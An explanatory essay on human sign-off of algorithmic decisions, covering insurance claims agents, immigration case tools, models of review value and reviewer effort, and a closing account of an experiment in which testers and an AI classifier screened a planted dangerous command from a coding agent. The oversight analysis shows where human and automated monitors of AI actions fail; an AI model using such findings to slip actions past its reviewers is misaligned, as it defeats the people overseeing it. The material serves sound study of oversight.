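# Algorithmic decisions with nominal human approval

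## How an algorithm's proposal becomes a person's decision

In many businesses and public agencies, a computer program now works out or drafts a decision, and a person with formal responsibility signs it off. Insurers use this arrangement to settle claims, immigration officials to pick cases for enforcement, and border police to choose whom to search. The program can be a short list of rules, a statistical model or a group of AI agents. The decision it recommends or drafts is a *proposal* until somebody approves it. The *reviewer* is the person who must approve, change or reject the proposal. The *decision subject* is the person or firm it concerns, such as a claimant or a borrower.

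Economists distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. The reviewer has formal authority, but real authority can lie with whoever configured the program. *Nominal approval* is sign-off that makes a decision officially human but has little or no effect on its content. *Meaningful review* is review by someone who has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome, and who uses them.

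### One claim from filing to appeal

The insurer Allianz has described one such process step by step. Its Project Nemo, which started in Australia in July 2025, handles claims for food that spoils when bad weather cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives the example of Laura, a customer in Adelaide who loses AUD 250 worth of food in a 20-hour outage and files a claim online.

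Seven AI agents, each a program with one task, then process the claim. A planner agent starts the process and a cyber agent handles data security. No person has seen the claim yet, but the online form has already determined most of the facts that anyone will consider. Claims that arrive as invoices require more interpretation. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes software that reads the text off the document and models that check fields such as the date and policy number against the policy data. When the system's confidence is low, the case goes to a person, but a date misread with high confidence does not trigger that review.

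Next, a coverage agent checks that Laura's policy pays for spoiled food after severe weather, a weather agent looks for an event that matches her claim, and a fraud agent looks for signs of fraud. A payout agent calculates the amount. An audit agent then reviews the process and sends a summary of the other agents' conclusions to a claims professional, who makes the payment decision. All this takes less than five minutes from when Laura files.

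So by the time a person looks, the storm, the cover, Laura's honesty and the value of her food have all become lines in a summary. The reviewer can in principle reopen any of them, but that means checking the policy and the weather data. The summary is also written by the same system whose work it describes. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) worry that summaries may give medical reviewers in American health insurance a notion of the "right" answer before they begin. They raise this as a concern rather than a finding, and add that there is little evidence on how well these tools work in insurance.

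The way cases are assigned and ordered for review also affects the result. Allianz sends possible rejections to experienced claims handlers, so more practised staff review the cases where a mistake would hurt the customer. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), which applies business rules to a pool of records and lists the matches in order of priority. An official who works through that list does not see the people whom the rules left out.

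Laura's claim probably ends with a payment, so a claim that runs into trouble better illustrates the official record and the appeal. US Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, publishes its rules for such claims. Since January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has run a trial called WISeR in six states, in which private firms use "enhanced technology" and clinicians to check selected treatments. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a provider can ask for approval in advance. If the provider instead treats the patient and sends the bill, the regional Medicare contractor suspends the claim and passes it to the reviewing firm, which asks for the medical records. Once the records are complete, the firm has three days to conclude whether Medicare should pay. It sends the contractor its conclusion and a log of the medical review, which is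 kept for later audit. If no records arrive within 45 days, the contractor denies the claim without anyone having judged the treatment.

A letter refusing advance approval must explain the refusal in detail and tell the provider how to resubmit the request and how to ask for a conversation with one of the firm's clinicians. CMS allows unlimited resubmissions. The provider can formally appeal only after delivering the treatment, billing for it and having the claim denied. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes a different route for patients with private insurance, who first appeal internally to the plan and then seek external review by an independent body.

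Mello and colleagues report that patients appeal only a small fraction of denials, partly because they find the insurers' letters hard to understand. They also report that one study of Medicare Advantage plans (the privately run version of Medicare) found that nearly 82% of appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are probably likelier to appeal, so the share of all denials that are wrong may be lower than 82%. Still, the figure suggests that an appeal process leaves many mistakes in place if hardly anyone uses it.

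### What the reviewer receives

Nemo's reviewer gets a summary and an amount. Systems differ in how much of the finished decision they give the reviewer, and this affects how much work it takes to disagree.

People have the most left to decide when an algorithm gives them a score with a recommendation. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a judge who sees a program's estimate of the risk of reoffending and must still use the case file and the law to decide on parole or a sentence. The Home Office's IPIC tool leaves less to decide, because an official either accepts or rejects the recommended action. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must write an explanation only when they reject a recommendation, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. In an account published by the ICO, the UK data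 protection regulator, the Home Office replies that the tool only makes recommendations and that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Both descriptions can be true. But lawyers for migrants, quoted in a later Privacy International complaint, say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording reasons, and an auditor cannot tell from such a file whether the official considered the recommendation carefully.

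A reviewer given a pre-filled form corrects the fields that look wrong, which works better for catching an absurd date than a plausible but incorrect one. A fully drafted letter or ruling also includes the reasoning. Mello and colleagues note that tools for insurers often generate the correspondence as well as the recommendation. A reviewer who agrees with the recommendation can send the letter as drafted, while one who disagrees may have to write another.

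Batch approval goes furthest in this direction, because one action approves many cases. *Humanizing pulmonary care in the era of acoustic artificial intelligence* recounts a lawsuit alleging that clinicians at the US insurer Cigna signed off on more than 300,000 denials in ten weeks, an average of 1.2 seconds each, which would have left no time to open the files.

In some systems, a decision takes effect unless someone vetoes it within a set time. A distracted reviewer then lets every decision through, whereas a rule requiring approval would hold them all up. An AI agent working on someone's computer may ask permission before each action, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment. The reviewer then faces a long series of small proposals, each hard to judge without knowing what the series will lead to. Many of these tools also give users the option to turn off the permission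 requests.

### Being necessary and being able to correct

Baum and Laux argue that an approval button and a veto button differ in kind, even though they look much alike on a screen. They define a person as "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, an arrangement they call a gate. A person is "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them, which they call a switch. An older scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, treats the difference as a single step between levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

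In the insurance systems, whether a person must approve the algorithm's proposal depends on the outcome. A person must approve every Nemo payment. Under WISeR's rules for advance approval, CMS specifies that a clinician must confirm a refusal on medical grounds before it is issued, but it specifies no such step before an approval. Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025.

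A gate does not guarantee any correction, because someone who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without judgment, still fully meets the definition of being in the loop. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the word *overseer* for a person who is prepared and positioned to monitor the process and to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They count this as a switch role, outside the default chain of decision. This fits claims work slightly awkwardly, since the person who must approve is usually also the safeguard everyone relies on. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but warn that this creates conflicts of interest and weakens critical distance.

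One of their remedies is a second layer of review, in which somebody else looks at patterns across many decisions. Allianz does something similar with management dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with the actual claim outcomes. This can catch drift early, but it would catch much less if handlers approved whatever they received, because outputs and outcomes would then match even when both were wrong.

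A person can change a decision by stepping in before it takes effect, but reading a log afterwards only lets them change future decisions. They can also set limits before the system runs. Baum and Laux think this may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast and too often for anyone to follow. A user does roughly this when they give an agent a list of permitted actions instead of answering every prompt.

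Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would stop using the language of loops for current decision systems, though they accept it for the remote control of robots and for programs that keep learning from human feedback. They argue that "human in the loop" is a reassuring label, much like greenwashing, that hides what the person does. Yet one of the questions they would ask instead is whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or acts only when someone tells it to, which is the same distinction as the one between the switch and the gate.

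### What a reviewer needs

Accounts of meaningful review mostly agree on a few requirements. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own conduct (which an exhausted reviewer may lack) and the motivation to do the job properly. In office work, this means reviewers need information, time, skill, authority and independence.

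Any one of these conditions can be missing, and the file will still show the same name and the same approval. Suppose that at another insurer, the software proposes refusing a claim like Laura's because it looked up the weather for the wrong postcode. The reviewer may see only "no qualifying weather event" and no postcode, and so be unable to spot the mistake. Or the postcode may be one click away, but the reviewer has only twenty seconds per case. Or the reviewer may have time to open the weather record but not know that the software makes this sort of mistake. This gap is realistic. When Mello and colleagues assessed AI tools at Stanford Health Care, some of the staff who prepared insurance requests had a very limited understanding of how generative AI works and where it fails. Or the reviewer may spot the error but need a supervisor's consent to reverse a refusal. Or the reviewer may be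 able to reverse it alone but have a bonus that shrinks with each payout.

The bonus is invented, but WISeR gives firms a real incentive of this type. CMS pays the reviewing firms a share of the savings, and in advance approval they earn it through refusals. But a firm earns nothing for a refusal that it reverses on a resubmission within 120 days, CMS can take money back after a successful appeal, and a quality score adjusts the rate. It is hard to judge from the rules alone whether these provisions are enough to keep a firm's clinicians independent.

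Independence also depends on how the person reaches a judgment. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have formed the same judgment by other means, or could only reach it through the system's picture of the case. A handler who reads the policy and then the summary is in a better position than one who has only ever read summaries. Even a well-placed reviewer may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, sometimes despite conflicting evidence.

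### Quasi-automation

Sometimes the conditions are missing because nobody meant the person to decide. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for an otherwise fully automated system that includes a human as a basic rubber stamp.

Wagner's first case is the driver of a partly self-driving car, who needs around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 to regain adequate control. That is too slow in an emergency, so the driver's presence mostly reassures the public and provides someone to hold liable. The second is the police officer who receives the name of an air passenger flagged by an algorithm. In theory the officer can ignore the flag, but in practice the officer searches the passenger, partly because the force uses the searches to test the algorithm. His evidence for this is thin and rests partly on conversations with people who knew the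 practice. The third is the outsourced Facebook moderator, who had a few seconds for each image. One algorithm chose what the moderator saw, and another checked the answers for consistency.

Wagner suggests seven signs of quasi-automation. The person has little time, low qualifications for the task, little support, incomplete information, and no real power to change the result, or hardly ever uses it. The person also adapts to the system rather than the other way round, and carries heavy liability. Liability may explain why the reviewer is there, whereas the other signs describe what the reviewer lacks. Wagner adds a legal motive for involving a person, since rules for fully automated decisions may not apply once a human takes part. UK law has since narrowed that gap by treating a decision without meaningful human involvement as solely automated, as the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*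 explains.

Rare disagreement is the easiest of these signs to count and to misread. The *override rate* is the share of all proposals that reviewers change or reject. A low rate may mean that reviewers aren't checking the proposals, or that the proposals are nearly always right. Two other measures help distinguish these cases. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers correct, and the *wrongful override rate* is the share of right proposals that they turn into wrong decisions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise want effective oversight to reduce both the risks from the AI and those that human intervention introduces.

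Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewers in each office change a total of 30, an override rate of 3%. In the first office, the reviewers correct 20 wrong proposals and make 10 right ones wrong. Their detection rate is 40%, their wrongful override rate is about 1%, and the office issues 40 wrong decisions instead of the 50 it would have issued without reviewers. In the second office, the reviewers correct 5 wrong proposals and make 25 right ones wrong. Their detection rate is 10%, their wrongful override rate is about 2.6%, and the office issues 70 wrong decisions, 20 more than it would have issued without reviewers.

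An office usually cannot work out these figures from its own files, because it does not know which proposals were wrong. One way to estimate them is to place proposals known to be wrong, called *seeded errors*, in the reviewer's queue. If reviewers catch 12 out of 40, the estimated detection rate is 30%. This estimate assumes that seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones and that reviewers cannot tell the two apart.

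## What theory says an approval step is worth

An approval step costs money, and it can create mistakes as well as remove them. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay a claim, the step's value depends on the share of proposals that are wrong (e), the detection rate (d), the wrongful override rate (f), the loss from one wrong decision (L) and the cost of reviewing one case (c).

With no reviewer, every wrong proposal becomes a wrong decision, so the expected loss per case is e·L. A reviewer leaves a share e·(1 − d) of cases wrong by missing errors, and makes a further share (1 − e)·f wrong by rejecting good proposals. The value of review per case is the loss it prevents minus its cost:

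V = L[e·d − (1 − e)·f] − c

In a hypothetical office with 10,000 claims, reviewers catch 60% of the algorithm's wrong proposals and wrongly override 1% of the right ones. If 5% of the proposals are wrong, the reviewers correct 300 of the 500 errors and spoil 95 of the 9,500 right proposals, so the office issues 295 wrong decisions instead of 500. If the supplier improves the algorithm until only 1% of its proposals are wrong, the same reviewers correct 60 of the 100 errors but spoil 99 right proposals. The office then issues 139 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if there were no review.

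The reviewers are as good as before, but they now see 99 right proposals for every wrong one, and they may mistakenly overturn any of the right ones. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if d/f is larger than the odds that a proposal is right. Here d/f is 60, so review reduces wrong decisions at an error rate of 5%, where the odds are 19 to 1, but adds to them at 1%, where the odds are 99 to 1. The break-even error rate is about 1.6%, not counting the reviewers' time.

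At an error rate of 5%, review prevents 205 wrong decisions in 10,000, so the office should spend at most about 2% of L, the loss from a wrong decision, on reviewing each case. If a wrong decision on Laura's spoiled food costs AUD 250, the limit is AUD 5.13, which pays for about five minutes of the claims professional's time at an assumed AUD 60 an hour.

Assuming that every mistake does equal harm is often unrealistic. A patient who goes without treatment may lose far more than an insurer that pays for an unnecessary one. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 proposed refusals, and a wrongful refusal does ten times the harm of a wrongful payment. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewers correct 60 wrongful refusals, which is worth as much as avoiding 600 wrongful payments, and they add only 99 wrongful payments. Review is then worth having again, provided it doesn't cost too much. This is an argument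 for rules like WISeR's, which require a clinician to confirm a medical refusal but not an approval.

The formula also works less well for decisions about amounts, where a reviewer can replace one wrong figure with another. It omits benefits beyond the case under review, such as corrections that developers use to fix the algorithm.

### Why the override rate cannot show whether review is real

In the symbols of the value formula, the override rate is

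e·d + (1 − e)·f

Corrections and spoiled cases both raise the override rate, but they have opposite effects on V.

A careful reviewer and a careless one might each review proposed decisions on 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrong, and override 3%. The careful reviewer corrects 300 errors and overturns no correct proposals, leaving 200 wrong decisions. The careless one overrides proposals at random, which corrects 15 errors but overturns 285 correct proposals, leaving 770 wrong decisions.

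Even if the error rate were known, one equation could not determine both d and f. If 5% of proposals are wrong and people override 3% of all proposals, the detection rate d could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

Random overriding does harm whenever fewer than half of the proposals are wrong. If a reviewer rejects a share r of cases regardless of their content, then d and f both equal r, and V becomes L·r·(2e − 1) − c. A manager who sets a minimum override rate to prevent nominal approval could cause this, since rejecting a few files at random is the quickest way to meet the target. A reviewer who never overrides does less damage, because V is then −c.

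### How much checking a reviewer will do

The values of d and f, treated as fixed so far, depend partly on how carefully the reviewer checks. The reviewer bears the effort of checking, while most of the loss from a mistake falls on somebody else. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming as a decision that weighs the effort of checking against its benefit, and cites research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious.

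Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task. The worker's gain from checking is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance of noticing the error, times what a correction is worth to the worker after the trouble of redoing the task, minus the effort of checking. This is close to V, except that the stakes are the worker's own and there is no term for wrongful overrides.

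One detection curve that they use is d = 1 − exp(−αs), where s is the checking effort and α is the reviewer's skill. Suppose α is 0.5 per minute, so that two minutes of checking catch 63% of errors, and that catching an error is worth 100 minutes of work to the reviewer. The reviewer will keep checking until another moment of it costs more than it is likely to bring. Ignoring wrongful overrides, that gives these results:

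| Share of proposals wrong | Minutes of checking | Detection rate | Errors missed in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 | 60% | 200 |
| 4% | 1.4 | 50% | 200 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 33% | 200 |
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 200 |
| 1% | 0 | 0% | 100 |

When the algorithm's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, the reviewer checks less, so the number of missed errors stays the same and the whole improvement goes into saved time. The number stays exactly the same because of the particular curve used here, and this requires a reviewer who knows the error rate. The reviewer in the table is making a sensible choice given what they stand to lose, without any laziness or automation bias.

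Huang and colleagues show that a better AI can lower the quality of the work. In their default example, a worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time, gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Suppose this worker is very bad at checking the AI's work, and doing the task by hand takes effort worth 1 unit. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the worker does best to keep working by hand. If it improves to 70%, the worker does best to leave every task to the AI, and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. This makes the worker slightly better off but the employer, who has more at stake in each task, worse off.

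The switch in this example is sudden, partly because the basic model has no rising cost of relying on the AI more. When Huang and colleagues add one, the change becomes gradual. They also let workers misjudge the AI, and find that overestimating it leads to more unchecked work. Rewarding workers for checking, where an employer can observe it, reduces unchecked work.

The model leaves out wrongful overrides, in which a reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one, and this is a more serious weakness for approval work. Without them, more checking always improves accuracy. The omission also affects how to read the 9% detection rate that Huang and colleagues calculate, as an illustration, from one clinician's results on 38 chest X-ray cases. If the clinician also changed some of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, the true detection rate was higher, because those errors offset some of the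 clinician's corrections.

Reviewers who doubt a proposal must still decide whether to override it. If they expect the same blame for a wrongful override as for a missed error, they should override whenever the proposal seems more likely wrong than right. If a wrongful override brings three times as much blame, they should override only when they are at least 75% sure the proposal is wrong. Paperwork also discourages overrides, as with the Home Office's IPIC tool, where officials must explain their decision only when they reject the tool's recommendation.

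A higher bar for overriding lowers both the detection rate and the wrongful override rate, which can leave fewer errors overall. Suppose reviewers in the office where 1% of proposals are wrong become more reluctant to override, and their detection rate falls from 60% to 40% while their wrongful override rate falls from 1% to 0.2%. For every 10,000 proposals, they now correct 40 errors and add about 20, whereas before they corrected 60 and added 99. Whether reluctance helps depends on how much more accurate the reviewers' strong doubts are than their weak ones.

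### Formal and real authority

Economists studied this kind of approval inside firms long before it was applied to algorithmic decisions. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) asked why bosses who have the right to decide so often rubber-stamp what their subordinates suggest.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike at first, at least one of which would be a disaster. Both can put in effort to find out what the projects would yield. If the boss finds out, the boss picks the project that is best for the boss. If only the subordinate finds out, the boss approves whatever the subordinate recommends, because choosing blindly could mean choosing the disaster. In that case the subordinate has real authority, even though the boss still has formal authority.

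Let p be the probability that the boss finds out and q the probability that the subordinate does. B is the boss's payoff from the boss's own favourite project. The subordinate's favourite gives the boss a fraction α of that on average, which measures how well their interests agree. The boss's expected payoff is

p·B + (1 − p)·q·α·B − g(p)

where g(p) is the cost of the boss's own investigation. The boss investigates up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it brings, which is (1 − q·α)·B. So a boss looks less closely when the stakes are low, when the subordinate is diligent, and when the two want the same things.

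The model applies well to approval work, with the reviewer as the boss and the algorithm, together with the people who configured it, as the subordinate. The algorithm always has a proposal, so q is 1. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that both sides prefer the same project, so an informed reviewer would reject a share 1 − α of proposals. If that share is e and the stake is L, investigating gains the reviewer p·e·L, minus the cost. This is the value-of-review formula with no wrongful overrides. If the share of wrong proposals falls from 5% to 1%, the reward for investigating, before the cost, falls to a fifth.

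Aghion and Tirole argue that overload shifts real authority to subordinates. A boss with many subordinates has less attention for each, and so approves more projects without understanding them. Urgency has a similar effect, because when delay is harmful, a short investigation or none at all can be the best choice. In the 2017 slides *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Gans applied the overload idea to machines and suggested that human judgement may get worse as a person monitors more environments, until authority effectively passes to the machine.

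An uninformed boss still has some power, though. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider projects that would leave the boss worse off than doing nothing. The boss can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows that the recommendation isn't one of those projects. A claims reviewer could similarly refuse to sign a denial unless the file contains the postcode and the weather record behind it, which takes much less work than reopening the whole claim.

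They also consider a boss who lets projects go ahead and can stop them later at a cost. The boss steps in only when the loss is larger than that cost. This arrangement is close to what Baum and Laux call a switch, and it suggests that many small mistakes will stand even when the overseer notices them.

Override counts measure real authority no better than they measure accuracy. Aghion and Tirole point out that subordinates may not propose projects they expect the boss to reject. Likewise, developers may adjust an algorithm until it stops making proposals that reviewers reject. The override rate would then fall because the reviewers had influenced the system. To encourage initiative, a boss may also build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, and so seldom overrule anyone while still deciding those matters.

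The analogy has limits. The boss in the model learns either everything or nothing, while a reviewer with a machine-written summary learns a little and may mistake it for the whole. The boss also keeps the payoff, whereas a claims handler is an employee with a small personal stake. And one of the model's main results doesn't transfer well. Aghion and Tirole find that some overload is good for a firm, because a busy boss can credibly promise not to interfere, which makes subordinates work harder. Software doesn't work harder when its reviewer is busy. Perhaps the team that builds it does, but without some such effect, overloading the reviewer only does harm.

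### Giving the decision to a person or an AI

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted this model to ask who should have the final say. In their version, an organisation has both a human employee and an AI. The AI finds the best option for the organisation with a fixed probability a, at no extra cost. The employee learns what the options are worth with probability h, which depends on how much effort they make. Whoever has the final say picks their favourite option if they know it, and otherwise accepts the other's suggestion.

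The employee works harder when they have the final say. Under AI authority, the employee's effort matters only when the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − a. Under human authority, effort benefits the employee unless the AI's choice would have suited them just as well. In both cases, effort falls as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues call the extreme case falling "asleep at the wheel".

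Their simplest version of the cost of effort shows how adding an AI can leave an organisation worse off. Suppose the employee's favourite option is worth 80% of the best possible result to the organisation, and the organisation's favourite is worth 80% of the best possible result to the employee. With no AI, the employee makes a full effort and the organisation gets 80% of the best result. Now add an AI that finds the best option half the time. If the AI has the final say, the employee's chance of finding anything falls to 50% and the organisation gets 70%. If the employee has the final say, that chance is 60% but the organisation gets only 68%. Both results are worse than the 80% it got without the AI. When the AI has the final say, it must find the best option more than 75% of the time before the organisation gains anything.

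From this, Athey and colleagues derive four types of AI. A very reliable one should replace the employee. A weaker one should assist an employee who keeps the final say, provided that the employee's effort doesn't drop much. If effort drops a lot, the organisation may want an AI that is less reliable than it could be, so that the employee stays alert, or an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices the employee dislikes enough to work to prevent them.

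This model implies that the right to decide motivates people only if they can use it. A company that gives a reviewer the final say on paper, but makes clear that it expects a signature, will probably get the same lower effort from the reviewer as if the AI had the authority to decide.

The model's assumptions favor the AI, however. In the basic version, the AI either recommends the best option or makes no suggestion. Athey and colleagues add an AI that sometimes recommends a worse option, but the employee in their model still does the research before seeing what the AI has found, whereas a reviewer often starts from a finished proposal. The model also assumes that everyone knows how good the AI is, which is rarely true of a system that an office has just bought. Deliberately making an AI worse is also a poor remedy in practice when its mistakes harm claimants or patients.

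### How much faster the work can go

Suppose a person working without an algorithm takes 20 minutes per case and so finishes three an hour. If an algorithm prepares each proposal and the person reviews it in 2 minutes, the person can finish 30 an hour, ten times as many. If the review takes 12 minutes, the person can finish five an hour, about 1.7 times as many. A faster algorithm would change neither figure. At the 1.2 seconds per denial alleged in the lawsuit against Cigna, the person could finish 1,000 times as many cases as without the algorithm.

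Organisations that want large savings therefore have a strong reason to keep reviews short. Whether a longer review is worth it depends on how many more errors it catches. Suppose that 5% of proposals are wrong, that a 2-minute review catches 20% of the errors and a 12-minute review 60%, and that the number of wrongful overrides stays the same. For 10,000 claims, the longer review takes 1,667 more hours and corrects 200 more errors, so each extra correction takes a little over eight hours. If only 1% of proposals are wrong, each extra correction takes almost 42 hours.

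Missed errors can also create later work through complaints, appeals and corrections. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) includes this work in the human time that a case takes. If 4% of cases slip through a 2-minute review and later take an hour each to put right, the average case takes 4.4 minutes, and the speed-up is about 4.5 instead of 10. If 2% slip through a 12-minute review, the average is 13.2 minutes and the speed-up is about 1.5. Counting rework narrows the gap between the two reviews, though the short one is still much faster. But this counts only the office's own time, so a wrongful refusal that is never appealed adds no rework to the total.

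Waits can also grow even when the average time per case falls. A single reviewer might receive a case every 33 minutes on average, at random times. Each case takes about 20 minutes by hand, give or take 10. With AI, each takes 2 minutes, but 4% come back and need five more hours. The average human time per case falls from 20 minutes to 14, but by Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, the average wait before the reviewer starts on a case rises from about 19 minutes to about 96, because other cases wait while the reviewer fixes one that came back.

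That result depends on one reviewer handling everything in a single queue, and on each piece of rework arriving as one long block. An office could shorten the wait by giving rework to a separate team, although the rework would still take the same number of hours. Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge that treating a whole team as one pool of attention is a simplification.

More worryingly, the model implies that an overloaded office checks least when it has the most cases. Every minute spent on one file delays all the files behind it, so when a queue builds up, the sensible response is to check only the riskier cases and to spend less time even on those.

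### Human checking as the scarce input

Several papers from 2026 start from a similar premise, that if machines can produce proposals almost without limit, the number of people able to check them determines how fast work can proceed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of outputs times the review time for each cannot exceed the reviewers' available hours. Reviewing 10,000 claims at 12 minutes each takes 2,000 hours. A team with 1,500 hours can review 7,500 claims properly, give each claim 9 minutes, hire more people, or let the backlog grow.

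Patent offices offer some evidence of what organisations do under this pressure. The paper reports that when a promotion gives examiners less time for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, adds that machines can do some of the checking. In his example, automatic tests cover 20% of the checking, and people have time for half of the rest. The share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the volume doubles with the same staff, people can cover only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 40%. If automatic tests could do all the checking, more volume would not lower the share.

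Gan assumes that some checking will always need a person, because organisations can't fully hand over certification and liability. This assumption is as much about institutions as technology. The formula also measures how much gets checked, not how many errors remain. If the office checks the riskiest 40% of cases, it may catch most of the mistakes. Gan's own data also raise doubts about a fixed supply of reviewers. At ICLR, a large AI research conference, the number of reviews per submission has stayed at about four since 2021 despite the growth in papers. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers have become less confident, so the quality of each review may have suffered.

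He also warns that an office that automates junior jobs today could run short of good reviewers in ten or twenty years, because people may learn to judge work by doing it themselves. He says this prediction is untested.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the idea to the whole economy by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of verifying rises with the expert's wage and with the time it takes for a mistake to become apparent, and falls with the expert's experience. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn that an investment was bad. Tasks that are cheap to automate are safe to hand over if verifying them is affordable. The danger arises when verification is too expensive, because firms can profit by handing the tasks over anyway.

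The claim that human verification caps the value of AI has two problems. First, Catalini and colleagues combine human and machine work in a standard Cobb-Douglas formula, which has no ceiling. If the two count equally, a hundredfold increase in verified machine work with no extra human work still makes the combined input ten times as large. A shortage of checkers slows growth, but a hard cap would require the verifiable share of machine work to shrink about as fast as machine work expands. Second, they count any check that becomes measurable, such as a software test, as machine work, so verification is by definition whatever machines can't yet do. They argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, since the two may share blind spots. That risk is real, but its size has to be measured in experiments and doesn't follow from the definition.

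The position of the human step matters as well as its length. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps, some of which an AI can carry out in an unbroken chain. The gains in their model depend on how the steps suited to AI cluster together as well as on how many there are. Consistent with this, they find that AI is more likely in practice to carry out a step if it also carries out the neighbouring ones. This suggests that a required sign-off in the middle of a process reduces the gains by more than the minutes it takes, because it breaks the chain. A single check at the end leaves the chain intact, but by then an early mistake may have affected every later step.

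The economist Jakub Growiec distinguishes *partial automation*, where at least one essential mental task still needs a person, from *full automation*, where none does. *Industry 4.0?* (Growiec, 2023) explains that under partial automation, human thought and software complement each other, so the scarcity of human thought limits what additional software can achieve. Under full automation, they can replace each other, and output can grow with the stock of machines alone.

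The 20-minute case is a small example of this. As long as the 12-minute review remains, no algorithm can raise output per person above about 1.7 times the original. If the office removes the review, output depends only on how many computers it has.

Growiec (2025), in *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth*, chose parameters for this model that roughly match US data from 1968 to 2019. With these parameters, and with human mental work held constant, doubling the amount of software raises the combined input by about 14%, and an infinite amount would raise it by only about 22%. The formula that Catalini and colleagues use sets no maximum. Much of the disagreement about human bottlenecks therefore depends on one parameter, how easily software can replace people. Growiec's value describes a whole economy over five decades, mostly before modern AI, so it may be a poor guide to claims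 handling today.

Growiec also shows that a human bottleneck need not stop growth. If machines contribute to research and new knowledge makes further research easier, growth can continue under partial automation, because better technology makes the remaining human work more productive. In an approval office, this would mean tools that help reviewers reach sound judgements faster, for example by showing the policy clause and the weather record side by side. A tool that only makes it quicker to click "approve" would also raise measured output.

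Nominal approval fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is formally partial automation but almost as fast as full automation. A person must approve every decision but spends hardly any time on it. An office can therefore get most of the gains of removing the human step while keeping the reviewer's name on every file. It loses the term e·d in the formula, but this loss won't show up in its accounts because the office usually doesn't know how many proposals were wrong.

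## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

Researchers can plant known errors to measure how often reviewers catch them, a rate that can't be determined from an office's own files. They have run such experiments, and some closely related ones, with software testers, students, recruiters, bankers and data analysts.

### One dangerous command among many routine ones

The AI company Anthropic sells a programming agent, Claude Code, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the user approves or rejects a command when a permission prompt appears. In auto mode, a second AI program, the classifier, checks each action and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two modes.

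Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

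The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. The other combinations follow from those figures:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
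| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers rarely caught what the classifier missed, though this is a common reason for keeping a person in the process. They stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of the 116 that it let through. At the higher rate, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% with the classifier alone to only 89.6%.

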